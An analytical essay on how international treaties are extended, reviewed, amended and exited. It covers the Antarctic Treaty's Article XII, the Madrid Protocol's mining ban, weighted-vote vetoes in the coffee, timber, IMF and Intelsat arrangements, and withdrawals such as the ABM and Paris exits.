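The treaty had 58 parties in May 2025, according to the Centre for International Law's *1959 Antarctic Treaty*. Half of them are "consultative parties", which are the twelve original members and the states that joined later and do substantial research in Antarctica. These 29 make the decisions, and every decision needs the approval of all of them. The other 29 attend the yearly meetings but have no decision-making powers (Daily Maverick 2025).

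### The mistaken belief in an expiry date

The Antarctic Treaty "runs indefinitely", as the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Polar Prospects* (1989). The year 1991 was only the first in which a consultative party could call a review conference, although the Los Angeles Times' *France Urges Antarctic ‘Nature Reserve’* reported in 1989 that the treaty would expire then. *Polar Prospects* concluded that the date probably mattered less than some people suggested, but that perceptions of it were important.

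After 1991 passed, people began to say, wrongly, that the treaty would expire in 2048. A review becomes possible that year under the Madrid Protocol, a separate 1991 agreement that bans mining in Antarctica. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2024), from a coalition of environmental groups, traces the mistake to the Protocol's 50-year review clause and to a fear that greed will win in the end. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the "50-year ban" a misconception, since the ban has no time limit. A review in 2048 would take place only if a consultative party requested it, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) points out.

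The consultative parties have tried to correct the false belief that the mining ban expires. In 2016 they unanimously reaffirmed the ban in a resolution that the United States had initiated, partly in response to inaccurate press reports, according to Maritime Professional. They warned against the same belief again in the Helsinki Declaration of 2023. The belief matters in practice because a government that expects the ban to end may start preparing to mine.

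### How Article XII works

Article XII of the Antarctic Treaty sets out two ways to change the treaty, and attaches a right to leave to the second:

1. At any time, the consultative parties can agree unanimously on an amendment. It enters into force when all of them have ratified it.
2. Since June 23, 1991, any consultative party can also request a conference of all the parties to review the treaty.
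3. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the parties present, including a majority of the consultative parties. If all 58 came, it would need 30 votes, at least 15 of them from consultative parties.
4. The amendment still enters into force only when every consultative party has ratified it.
5. If that has not happened two years after the parties received the text, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years later.

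Suppose a conference adopts an amendment and the parties receive it on July 1, 2027. All but one of the 29 consultative parties ratify it. From July 1, 2029, any of the 58 parties can give notice of withdrawal, and the first withdrawal could take effect on July 1, 2031.

Every party has this right to withdraw, including those that voted against the amendment and the one that refused to ratify it. The right has no deadline, so on a literal reading a state could wait until 2040 to give notice, even if the last ratification had arrived by then.

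A non-consultative party that does not ratify an amendment within two years of its entry into force is "deemed to have withdrawn" from the treaty, whereas under tacit renewal a party that does nothing remains bound.

The treaty provides no other way to withdraw. Since its drafters allowed withdrawal only in these circumstances, a government could hardly argue that they meant to allow it in others. To withdraw in other circumstances, it would need the consent of all the parties or one of the Vienna Convention's special grounds.

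### The American demand for an exit from the mining ban

The Antarctic Treaty does not mention mining, and by the late 1980s its members disagreed about whether to allow it. The United States supported a 1988 convention that would have permitted mining under controls, while France wanted a nature reserve. In April 1991 negotiators in Madrid agreed on a draft protocol that would ban mining for at least fifty years. After that, lifting the ban would require the consent of all 26 countries that were consultative parties in 1991. The chief American delegate, Curtis Bohlen, welcomed the draft and stressed that it was "not a permanent ban", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Antarctic Mining Ban Gains Ground*.

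In June the United States refused to sign. The other 25 were ready to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*. Bohlen objected that the draft did not guarantee a right to modify the ban later and asked for a "fail-safe amendment process". His remarks come from a New York Times report reprinted in the newsletter of the Antarctican Society (1991), an American club. The newsletter's editor, who had just talked to a State Department official, thought the United States wanted to settle how mining could resume before anyone found valuable minerals.

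The American delegation proposed letting any country leave the ban if an amendment that country had put forward was not in force within three years. Environmental groups called this a "walkout" clause, and the French delegate said he had heard no one else support it. On June 26, Britain's minister told the House of Commons that the parties had failed to agree on the review article (Hansard, 1991).

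A week later President George H. W. Bush accepted a compromise. In the statement held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), he said it protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations". The compromise lets a country leave over a stalled amendment only if a conference has adopted that amendment. A country that proposes mining and loses the vote therefore stays bound by the ban, whereas the American proposal would have let it leave after three years, even if it had lost 25 to 1.

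The United States got this much because there would have been no protocol without its signature. It probably settled for less than it had asked because it was isolated and because both houses of Congress had directed the administration in 1990 to work for an indefinite ban.

### What becomes possible in 2048

The Madrid Protocol entered into force in 1998. Article 25, which Japan's Biodiversity Center reproduces on its page *The Antarctic Treaty*, lets any consultative party request a review conference once fifty years have passed. The consultative parties can also amend the Protocol unanimously at any time, so they could lift the mining ban before 2048.

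| | Antarctic Treaty, Article XII | Madrid Protocol, Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First possible review | June 1991 | January 2048 |
| Votes to adopt a change | A majority of the parties at the conference, including a majority of the consultative parties | A majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 consultative parties of 1991 |
| Ratifications to bring it into force | All consultative parties | Three-quarters of the consultative parties, including all 26 of those from 1991 |
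| When a stalled change opens an exit | Two years after the parties receive it | Three years after adoption |
| Notice | Two years | Two years |

A change needs the votes of at least 20 of those 26 countries to reach three-quarters, so seven can stop it by voting no or abstaining. Once a change is adopted, any of the 26 can still block it by not ratifying. The three countries that have become consultative parties since 1991 cannot block it this way, because the 26 alone make up more than the required three-quarters of today's 29.

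Lifting the mining ban has an extra condition. The ban continues unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force, with an agreed way of deciding whether a project is acceptable and on what terms. Any amendment to the ban must include such a regime, which must protect the interests of both the countries that claim territory in Antarctica and those that reject the claims. The parties would have to negotiate something like the failed convention of 1988 before they could vote.

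The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *The Antarctic Treaty* judges, contrary to many press reports, that an attempt to lift the ban in 2048 is unlikely to succeed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research institute, also doubts that the ban could be lifted without the key parties' support. These judgments seem right about lifting the ban for everyone, but they are less informative about the chance that some countries will leave it.

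If a conference adopted a mining regime in July 2048 and one of the 26 refused to ratify it, any party could give notice from July 2051 and be free of the whole Protocol by July 2053. The ban would then bind only the parties that stayed. In the terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the adoption vote worsens the fall-back for opponents of mining. The ban continues for all if they block adoption, but if they refuse to ratify a regime that has been adopted, countries that want to mine can leave and do so without the rules that the conference agreed on. Some opponents might therefore ratify a regime that they dislike. This makes the adoption vote the most important one, and countries that want to keep the ban need seven of the 26 to oppose adoption.

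Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023) makes the related criticism that diplomats who rightly deny that the ban expires seldom add that it is still open to pressure.

A country that left the Protocol would remain in the Antarctic Treaty. Article 4 of *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (University of Oregon copy) makes the Protocol a supplement to the treaty, not an amendment. The country could open a mine, but it could not claim the land, protect the site with a military base or keep out inspectors from other consultative parties.

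### Why nobody has called a review conference

No consultative party has used its option under Article XII of the Antarctic Treaty to call a review conference in the 35 years since the option became available, and the parties have never formally amended the treaty. The Lowy Institute notes that a conference could have led to withdrawals and eventually put the treaty at risk. Every consultative party has much to lose if the treaty fails, because it freezes the territorial disputes.

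The Madrid Protocol also made a conference less likely, because in October 1991 it settled the question of mining, the most likely reason to call one that year. Diplomats had hoped an agreement would help prevent a review. *Polar Prospects* adds that the consultative parties were resisting growing interest in Antarctica at the United Nations, many of whose members had no say in running the continent. The parties wanted to show that their system worked, and a conference to reconsider it would not have helped.

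A conference also offers little that the yearly meetings do not. Its amendments need ratification by every consultative party, as do amendments that the consultative parties agree among themselves. A conference mainly adds a chance to leave the treaty, which is of no use to a government that wants to stay.

Almost any amendment that a review conference adopted would probably free every party to leave, even if they all supported it, because ratification is slow. All 26 consultative parties had to ratify the Madrid Protocol, which took more than six years. If a review conference had adopted it as an amendment in October 1991, the two-year limit would have passed in 1993, and any party could have left. The parties adopted an annex to the Protocol on liability for environmental emergencies in 2005, and the Australian Antarctic Program lists it as still not in force.

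### The review option compared with other rules

A party cannot get out of the Antarctic Treaty by refusing to cooperate. New START ended when one government did not answer an offer, but the Antarctic Treaty would stay in force even if all 58 governments ignored it. A state that wants to leave must first persuade at least half of the other consultative parties to vote for an amendment. It must then wait at least four years, while the others can plan their response or offer it something to stay.

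The majority therefore controls whether parties can leave. It can block withdrawal by rejecting every amendment at the conference and agreeing on any popular changes at a yearly meeting instead. An amendment agreed at a yearly meeting gives no party a right to leave if it goes unratified.

According to a Daily Maverick article (2025) on how the United States might leave the treaty, it could propose changes at the next annual meeting or call a review conference. Only the conference could let it leave, since it would stay bound if its proposal failed at an annual meeting.

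The majority could still unintentionally give a discontented state the right to withdraw. That state could call a conference and propose a popular measure, even one it did not want, such as a cap on tourist numbers. It could then vote for the measure, decline to ratify it and give notice two years later. The others could protest that this abused the clause, but the wording allows it. Drafters could prevent this by giving the right to withdraw only to parties that had ratified the stalled amendment, which would still let a state leave if others had blocked its proposal.

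Unhappy members cannot end the treaty by withholding agreement, but they can stay and block new rules. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that members of a sister body, which manages fishing and marine conservation around Antarctica, failed in 2026 to agree on a new marine protected area for the tenth year in a row. The treaty stays in force by default, but Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, told the New Zealand magazine The Listener that the whole system risks falling into disuse.

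The treaty's long life is weak evidence that the review option would keep in a state with a strong reason to leave, because no member has yet had much to gain by leaving. Richard Laws, who led the international committee for Antarctic science, wrote in 1991 that pressure for commercial mining would not come for a long time, if ever, and oil companies had shown little interest. If a member did have a strong reason to leave, the vote might not stop it, since 15 consultative parties is not many for a powerful government to win over. The United States helped gather 111 sponsors for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. But under the Madrid Protocol it would need the support of 20 countries from a fixed list, several of which have claims in Antarctica that they would not want a mining company to disregard.

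## Consent of designated parties and weighted votes

The Madrid Protocol gives each of 26 countries a veto over changes to the Antarctic mining ban. Other treaties reserve this power for a few of the strongest states, either by naming them or by giving them enough votes to block a change.

A veto over extension can end a treaty, whereas a veto over amendments, or over the ordinary decisions of an organization such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), leaves existing arrangements in place.

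### Amending the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Its original parties were the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (2019), a majority of all the parties, including all three original parties, must approve an amendment, and a majority that includes those three must then ratify it. The amendment then binds every party, even those that voted against it.

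Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela tried to use this rule to extend the ban to underground tests. They proposed an amendment in August 1988, and by late March 1989 enough parties had asked for a conference, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The three original parties then had to convene one.

The conference met in New York from January 7 to 18, 1991 (United Nations, *Amendment Conference of the States Parties*, 1991). The amendment could not pass if either the United States or Britain objected, and both did. A majority instead asked the conference's president to hold consultations on resuming work later (Hansard, 1991). Britain voted against that request, and a questioner in the House of Lords that June said it had voted with the United States (Hansard, 1991).

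The British government told Parliament that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was the best place to discuss nuclear testing (Hansard). This was a reasonable argument, because an amendment to the 1963 treaty would not have bound France and China, which had not signed it but were members of the conference. However, the conference decides by consensus, so Britain kept its veto there too.

States eventually negotiated the full nuclear test ban in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, as *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) describes. The new treaty gave more states a veto, because it enters into force only when 44 listed states have ratified it. India and North Korea are on the list and have not signed, which is one reason the ban is still not in force.

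Amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires the consent of designated parties. Under Article VIII, a majority of all the parties must approve an amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state that is a party and every party that sits on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency when the proposal circulates. The board has 35 members, most of them without nuclear weapons, and its membership changes, so a small country can hold a veto for a year or two. The same states must then ratify the amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties have never amended the treaty.

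Each nuclear-weapon state can block amendments to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but none had a veto over its extension in 1995, when a simple majority was enough. Drafters can therefore protect the strongest states against new obligations without letting any of them end the treaty by refusing to extend it.

### The arithmetic of a blocking minority

A state can also have a veto because it holds many votes. Let *t* be the share of the votes that a decision needs, and *s* the share that one state holds. If that state votes no, the others can supply at most 1 − *s*. The decision fails if 1 − *s* is less than *t*, that is, if *s* is greater than 1 − *t*.

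If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, a state with more than one-third can block it alone. At a threshold of 70 percent, a state needs more than 30 percent of the votes to block a decision, and at 85 percent it needs more than 15 percent. Raising the threshold therefore gives a veto to states with smaller shares of the vote, and at 100 percent every party has one.

A state loses its veto when its share of the votes falls to 1 − *t* or below, where *t* is the share required for a decision. This can happen even if the state keeps all its votes, because other members may gain some. For example, a state with 35 of 100 votes can block a decision that requires two-thirds of the votes. If the other members receive 10 more votes, it holds 35 of 110, or just under 32 percent, and can no longer block alone.

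Attendance can also change the result. Suppose a state with 250 of 1,000 votes opposes a proposal, members with a total of 200 votes are absent, and the other 550 votes are in favor. The proposal passes if the rule requires two-thirds of the votes cast, since 550 of 800 is about 69 percent, but fails if the rule requires two-thirds of all votes, since 550 of 1,000 is only 55 percent.

### Coffee: how Brazil's veto shrank

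Commodity agreements use weighted votes to decide on extension. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *International Coffee Agreement 1962* (1965), gave 1,000 votes to the exporting countries and 1,000 to the importing countries. Each country had five basic votes. The exporters divided the rest of their votes in proportion to their export quotas, and the importers in proportion to their recent imports. No country could have more than 400 votes.

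The agreement ran for five years, and its council could extend it with the support of a majority of all members, holding at least two-thirds of the total votes on each side. A country therefore needed 334 votes to block an extension alone.

If the basic votes took up their maximum of 150, the exporters had 850 left to divide, and Brazil's 39.2 percent of the quotas gave it about 333 of these. Its basic votes brought this to about 338, just enough for a veto. The United States, which accounted for roughly half of the world's coffee imports, was at the 400-vote limit and could block an extension from the importers' side.

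Under the same formula, Brazil's 30.8 percent share in the 1983 agreement would have given it about 267 votes, 67 too few to block a two-thirds decision. It would have needed a partner such as Colombia, whose share was 16.28 percent, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *International Coffee Agreement, 1983* (1983). As Koremenos notes, quota shares also determined voting weights, so when Brazil accepted a smaller share of exports, it gave up power over the agreement's future.

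The 1962 agreement also had a procedure for overriding a lone objector when a decision needed a two-thirds majority on each side:

1. If the proposal failed because of three or fewer countries on one side, the council could vote again within 48 hours.
2. If it failed again because of two or fewer, the council could hold a third vote within 24 hours.
3. If only one exporter or one importer prevented the majority on the third vote, the proposal passed.

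Each new vote needed the support of a majority of the members present and a simple majority of the votes on each side. Without the 400-vote limit, a country with more than half of its side's votes could have prevented the second ballot.

It is unclear whether this procedure applied to extensions. It covered decisions that needed a "distributed two-thirds majority vote", which the agreement defined by votes cast, while the extension clause counted total votes. Even if it did, Brazil or the United States could still have blocked an extension with the help of one other country on its side.

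### What happens to a member that rejects an extension

The coffee agreements have treated reluctant members in different ways. In 1981 the International Coffee Council extended the 1976 agreement by a year under a clause that required the support of 58 percent of the members, holding 70 percent of the votes on each side (*Extension of the International Coffee Agreement 1976*, 1981).

Under the council's 1981 resolution, the extended agreement applied only among governments that notified their acceptance by September 30, 1982. These governments had to include at least twenty exporters and ten importers, holding a majority of the votes in each group. A government whose legislature was slow could promise to apply the agreement provisionally, and then had until March 31, 1983 to accept formally. Under the 1983 agreement, a member that sent no acceptance also dropped out.

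The 2007 agreement reversed this default, so a member that does nothing remains a party. A member that rejects an extension must inform the council and the agreement's depositary in writing before the extension begins, and it then ceases to be a party.

| Agreement | If a member does nothing when the council extends | How a member that objects gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, 1962 | It stays | Ninety days' notice of withdrawal |
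| Coffee, 1976, as extended in 1981 | It drops out | By not sending an acceptance |
| Coffee, 1983 | It drops out | By not sending an acceptance |
| Coffee, 2007 | It stays | Written notice before the extension begins |
| Tropical timber, 2006 | It stays | Ninety days' notice of withdrawal |

The newer default seems better for keeping members, since a government that fails to act remains a party. But requiring fresh acceptances shows which governments still support the agreement, and the agreement would lapse if too few did.

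In March 2025 the International Coffee Council extended the 2007 International Coffee Agreement to February 1, 2028 (*Extension of the International Coffee Agreement 2007*, 2025). Members had approved a replacement in June 2022, but too few had completed their procedures to bring it into force. The council has moved the deadline for ratifying the replacement three times, most recently to July 2027. Extensions of the 2007 agreement may not exceed eight years in total. The original ten-year term ended in February 2021, so the council will have used seven of those years by February 2028.

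### The timber agreement in December 2026

The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 promotes trade in tropical timber from sustainably managed forests. Tractatenblad's *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* (2006), from the Dutch official treaty series, has the text. Countries that produce tropical timber hold 1,000 votes, and countries that import it hold another 1,000. The council decides on extension by "special vote", which requires:

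- at least two-thirds of the votes that producers cast, from at least half of the producers voting;
- at least 60 percent of the votes that consumers cast, from at least half of the consumers voting.

No producer was close to having a veto when the governments negotiated the agreement. The text's indicative allocation gave Brazil 157 votes, Indonesia 131 and Malaysia 105. If every producer voted, these three could block an extension together with 393 votes, but no two of them had enough. The fourteen African countries on the list also had too few, with 249 votes together.

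Consumer countries' votes depend mainly on their imports, but no country's votes may rise by more than 5 percent every two years. A consumer with 250 votes would need about twenty years to pass 400 and gain a veto, however fast its imports grew. No similar limit slows the loss of votes when a country's imports fall.

The International Tropical Timber Agreement entered into force on December 7, 2011 for ten years. Article 44 allowed the International Tropical Timber Council to extend it twice, for five years and then for three. The council used the first extension in 2021 and approved the second without meeting on May 27, 2024, according to its *Further Extension of the International Tropical Timber Agreement* (2024). The second extension runs from December 7, 2026 to December 6, 2029.

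If members have finished negotiating a successor by the final expiry date but it is not yet in force, Article 44 lets the council extend the old agreement until the new one takes effect. An EU document on EU Monitor is therefore not quite right to state that "No extension is possible beyond that date". New START had no such provision. The first preparatory meeting for a successor to the timber agreement was scheduled for November 13 and 14, 2026, in Yokohama, according to ITTO's *62nd session of the International Tropical Timber Council* (2026).

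The United States will not be part of the second extension. A presidential memorandum of January 7, 2026, in govinfo, listed the timber organization among the bodies the country would leave. The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006* records that the United States gave notice on July 23 and that its withdrawal took effect on October 21. Canada withdrew the same way in 2013 and rejoined in 2023.

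The American exit did not affect the extension, which the council had already approved. The agreement requires the council to redistribute votes when membership changes, so the remaining consumers take over the American votes. They may also have to pay more, since the two groups split the annual contributions equally, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27–31 October 2025* (2025).

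### The International Monetary Fund's 85 percent rule

The IMF has no end date, so its weighted votes decide only how it operates and whether its rules change. Members' votes depend mainly on their quotas, the amounts they contribute to the fund. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, but changing the quotas takes 85 percent of the total voting power. Amending the founding agreement takes the same 85 percent and the approval of three-fifths of the members.

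The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes. All the other members together have 83.5 percent, which falls short of the required majority. China and Japan, the next largest, have about 6 percent each. The members of the European Union hold about a quarter and could block a decision if they voted together.

The United States would lose its veto if its share of the votes fell to 15 percent. If its own votes stayed the same, the other members' votes would have to grow by about 12 percent. That would require an increase in their quotas, which the United States can veto. It can therefore block the loss of its own veto, which Brazil could not do when its coffee quota shrank.

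Members have also changed the threshold for amending the founding agreement. It was originally 80 percent of the votes, so a veto required more than 20 percent. An amendment that took effect in 1978 raised it to 85 percent, as the American share was falling below 20 percent.

A state can use such a veto by doing nothing. In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that doubled quotas and moved votes toward emerging economies, but it could not take effect without American acceptance. Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015, and it took effect the next month.

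### Intelsat's interim arrangements

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under a temporary agreement, with votes proportional to each member's share of the investment. The United States, through the company Comsat, held 61 percent, Western European countries held 30.5 percent, and Canada, Japan and Australia shared the rest.

Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5 percent at the start. The United States could block anything, since the others had only 39 percent. But it could not pass important decisions alone, and the Western Europeans could block them if they all voted together. Every share would shrink in proportion as new members joined, but the agreement limited the newcomers to 17 percent in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.6 percent.

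The agreement fixed a date for reopening these terms. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969, with the aim of having them in force a year later. The governments signed the permanent agreements in August 1971, and these took effect in February 1973, three years late. The delay did not harm the satellite service, because the temporary agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready.

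This default favored the United States, which could have kept its majority by rejecting every replacement. Instead it accepted a 40 percent limit on any member's votes in the new governing board. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, however many votes they held. The United States could block the first route alone but needed three other members to block the second.

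It probably gave way because it needed the others. An international satellite call requires a ground station at each end, and dissatisfied governments could have built their own regional systems.

### Withholding the veto from the strongest state

Designated parties are usually the strongest ones because the others most want them in the treaty. A test ban without the United States or the Soviet Union would have been worth little in 1963, so each could insist on a veto as a condition of joining. Longer lists, such as the 44 states designated by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the 26 designated by the Madrid Protocol, also give vetoes to weaker states, but the strongest keep theirs.

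A veto over amendments lets a state block new limits but not remove existing ones. In 1991 the United States could stop the Partial Test Ban Treaty from becoming stricter, but it could not have lifted the ban on atmospheric tests by amendment without the consent of Britain and the Soviet Union, which also had vetoes.

Drafters could deny the leading state a veto over extension by leaving it off the list of designated parties or, under weighted voting, by limiting its votes to no more than 1 − *t* of the total. The coffee agreement's limit of 400 votes was too high for this. With a two-thirds threshold, a limit of 333 would have removed the vetoes of both Brazil and the United States without a special override procedure.

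A limit on votes would not be enough by itself, for three reasons:

- The leading state may have allies. If it holds 33 percent of the votes, one small partner restores its veto. A rule like Intelsat's, under which all but three members can carry a decision, would force it to find more.
- It may persuade other states to stay away. If the rule counts all votes, as the coffee agreement's extension clause did, every absence helps the side that wants the treaty to lapse. Counting only the votes cast weakens this tactic, though it needs a quorum rule that the leading state cannot defeat by keeping its friends at home.
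- It may use its influence over the formula. Votes that adjust automatically to trade or output, as in the timber agreement, are safer than shares that members must renegotiate under a rule that gives the leading state a veto.

The extension would also have to bind the outvoted state. Under the 1983 coffee agreement, a member that disliked an extension could leave by not answering, so losing the vote would not have forced it to stay.

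Powerful states have sometimes accepted votes they could lose. The United States did so in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it wanted to last, and in the timber agreement, where little was at stake. Both treaties allowed it to withdraw on about three months' notice. A state that accepts a binding vote without a veto will probably ask for an exit clause in return, and the shorter the notice period, the less the vote binds it.

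## Leaving before the term ends: why extension rules seldom trap a determined state

A state that loses a vote on extension, or misses its window for a non-renewal notice, may still be able to withdraw. If withdrawing is easy, the extension rule has little influence on whether a powerful state stays in a treaty. The case for this view has three premises:

1. Most treaties with an extension rule also allow withdrawal.
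2. A powerful state can meet the conditions for withdrawal.
3. Withdrawing costs it little more than refusing to renew.

An extension rule rarely decides whether a state stays in a treaty if the treaty allows withdrawal, the state can meet the conditions for withdrawing, and withdrawal has few drawbacks. A state that gains enough from leaving to refuse renewal then also gains enough to withdraw before the term ends. There is good evidence that most treaties allow withdrawal and that powerful states can meet the conditions. It is much less certain that withdrawal has few drawbacks.

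### How many treaties allow withdrawal

Three counts found exit clauses in most of the treaties they covered. Koremenos found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of her 234 agreements. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) used the earlier sample of 142 agreements, and Helfer reports that 60 percent of those, or about 85, had an exit clause, including nearly all the human rights agreements. An older survey of treaties registered with the United Nations between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in almost 90 percent.

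Security agreements have exit clauses less often than other treaties, but every strategic arms treaty from SALT I to New START allowed withdrawal, as does the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Few treaties expressly forbid one party to leave (Helfer 2005, *Exiting Treaties*). One example is the 1934 treaty on the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba. The lease continues until both governments agree to change or end it, unless the United States abandons the base. The ban works because it binds the weaker party, while the stronger one occupies the land.

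Powerful states can usually avoid clauses that restrict early exit. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* treats withdrawal and sunset clauses as among the concessions other states can offer to reach agreement with a rising power. A treaty may therefore be easiest to leave when other states most need a powerful state to join.

Some governments have left organizations whose treaties had no exit clause. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. They returned within a few years, agreed to treat their departure as a pause in participation, and often paid part of the dues for the years they missed. The lack of an exit clause did not stop them from leaving, but it may have made their return easier, because the organizations could maintain that they had never left.

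### "Extraordinary events" and "supreme interests"

Under most exit clauses, a letter of two or three paragraphs is enough notice. Arms control treaties usually require more. Under their standard "extraordinary events" clause, found in New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the notice must describe the events.

A withdrawing state judges its own reasons. The lawyer Abram Chayes, whom Helfer quotes, wrote in 1972 that "the unilateral decision of the withdrawing party" determines whether events are extraordinary, relate to the treaty's subject and jeopardize supreme interests. The other parties can dispute the reasons but not vote on them, and the clause does not send the dispute to a court. The clause does guarantee a public explanation and a delay, during which the treaty still binds the withdrawing state.

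Drafters can set stricter conditions for withdrawal. Under the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, a state that gives notice during a conflict remains bound until peace has returned and the people the conventions protect have gone home. Other governments can check whether a war is over much more easily than whether a state's supreme interests are in danger.

Even a simple notice period works only if the leaving state respects it. In 2005 the United States left a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about consular rights. The protocol had no exit clause, so under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties the United States should have given at least twelve months' notice. The United States, which is not a party to that convention, set no notice period and apparently meant to leave at once.

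### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building a nationwide defense against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither would strike first if it could not stop the other's retaliation. The treaty had unlimited duration, so it never needed renewal, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice under the standard "extraordinary events" clause.

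President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal on December 13, 2001. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints his remarks and the notes that the United States sent that day to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The notes listed these events:

- several states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction, or were trying to, and some were prepared to use them against the United States;
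- a number of states were developing ballistic missiles, including long-range ones.

The United States concluded that it had to develop, test and deploy missile defenses. It did not accuse Russia of anything, and described their relationship as cooperative. The events it cited had built up over the three decades since 1972 and were arguably not "extraordinary", but the United States alone decided whether they qualified.

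Russia did not contest the United States' right to leave the ABM Treaty. President Vladimir Putin said that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances and that the decision was no surprise, but he called it mistaken (Russian Life's *Pres. Putin's Response to US ABM Withdrawal* (2001)). The withdrawal took effect on June 13, 2002.

Withdrawing from the ABM Treaty had few immediate consequences for the United States. Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on May 24, during the notice period. On June 14 Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which it had tied to the survival of the ABM Treaty, but START II had never entered into force.

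The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2021) argues that the long-term damage was much greater, because the United States has since spent tens of billions of dollars on homeland missile defenses that have proved ineffective and have fueled arms races with China and Russia. This is a strong criticism of the policy, but it is weak evidence that withdrawal itself did harm. Russia and China would have had the same reason to respond if the treaty had expired and the United States had built the same defenses.

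The ABM Treaty also lasted for nearly thirty years without anyone renewing it. President Ronald Reagan began a large missile defense program in 1983, but his administration argued for a looser reading of the treaty instead of withdrawing. If the treaty had needed both sides' consent every ten years from its entry into force in October 1972, Reagan would have had to decide in 1982, when he was already skeptical of arms treaties. He might have let it lapse, almost twenty years before it actually ended. Bush could have waited for the October 2002 deadline and left less than four months later than he did.

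Reagan may have stayed in the treaty partly because defenses that could stop a Soviet attack were far from ready in the 1980s, so he had less to gain from leaving. The treaty's survival is therefore only weak evidence that withdrawal would have had serious drawbacks.

### Other exits

| Treaty and leaving state | Notice period | Date of notice | Date of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, United States | Six months, with reasons | December 13, 2001 | June 13, 2002 |
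| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, United States | Six months, with reasons | February 2, 2019 | August 2, 2019 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea | Three months, with reasons | March 12, 1993, then suspended | Disputed |
| Paris Agreement, United States, first exit | One year, after a three-year minimum | November 4, 2019 | November 4, 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, United States, second exit | One year | January 27, 2025 | January 27, 2026 |
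| WHO, United States | One year, with dues paid | January 22, 2025 | January 22, 2026 |

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers and had no end date. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that broke the ban, which Russia denied. Washington gave notice in February 2019 and suspended its own obligations at the same time, and Russia then did the same. Sixteen days after the withdrawal took effect, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, so it had evidently prepared during the notice period.

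North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not clearly meet the conditions for withdrawal. In 1993 it gave notice, citing American and South Korean military exercises and the conduct of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty. North Korea suspended its notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On January 10, 2003, it announced that its exit would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of the notice period was left.

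The treaty does not provide for suspending a notice, and critics argued that North Korea had to give new notice to all the other parties. A new notice, if valid, would have taken effect in April 2003. The parties have never agreed on whether North Korea is still a member, and it tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The European Society of International Law's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* raises the question of whether Iran could lawfully use the same withdrawal clause.

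A minimum commitment period can delay a state's exit, as the two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement show. President Donald Trump announced the first in June 2017, but the agreement's three-year minimum barred notice until November 2019, and the notice then took a year to take effect. The United States was out for only fifteen weeks before President Joe Biden rejoined in February 2021. The minimum had passed by 2025, so Trump's second exit took one year.

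The WHO's constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country had paid its dues for the current financial year. Trump gave notice in July 2020, but Biden revoked it in January 2021, before it took effect. Trump gave notice again after returning to office. The United States left in January 2026 with about $260 million in dues unpaid, so it did not meet Congress's condition.

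In all these cases, the state that wanted to leave was able to. Delay was the only condition that ever made a difference, because it twice left time for an election that led the government to change its mind or shortened the state's absence.

### Does withdrawing cost more than refusing to renew?

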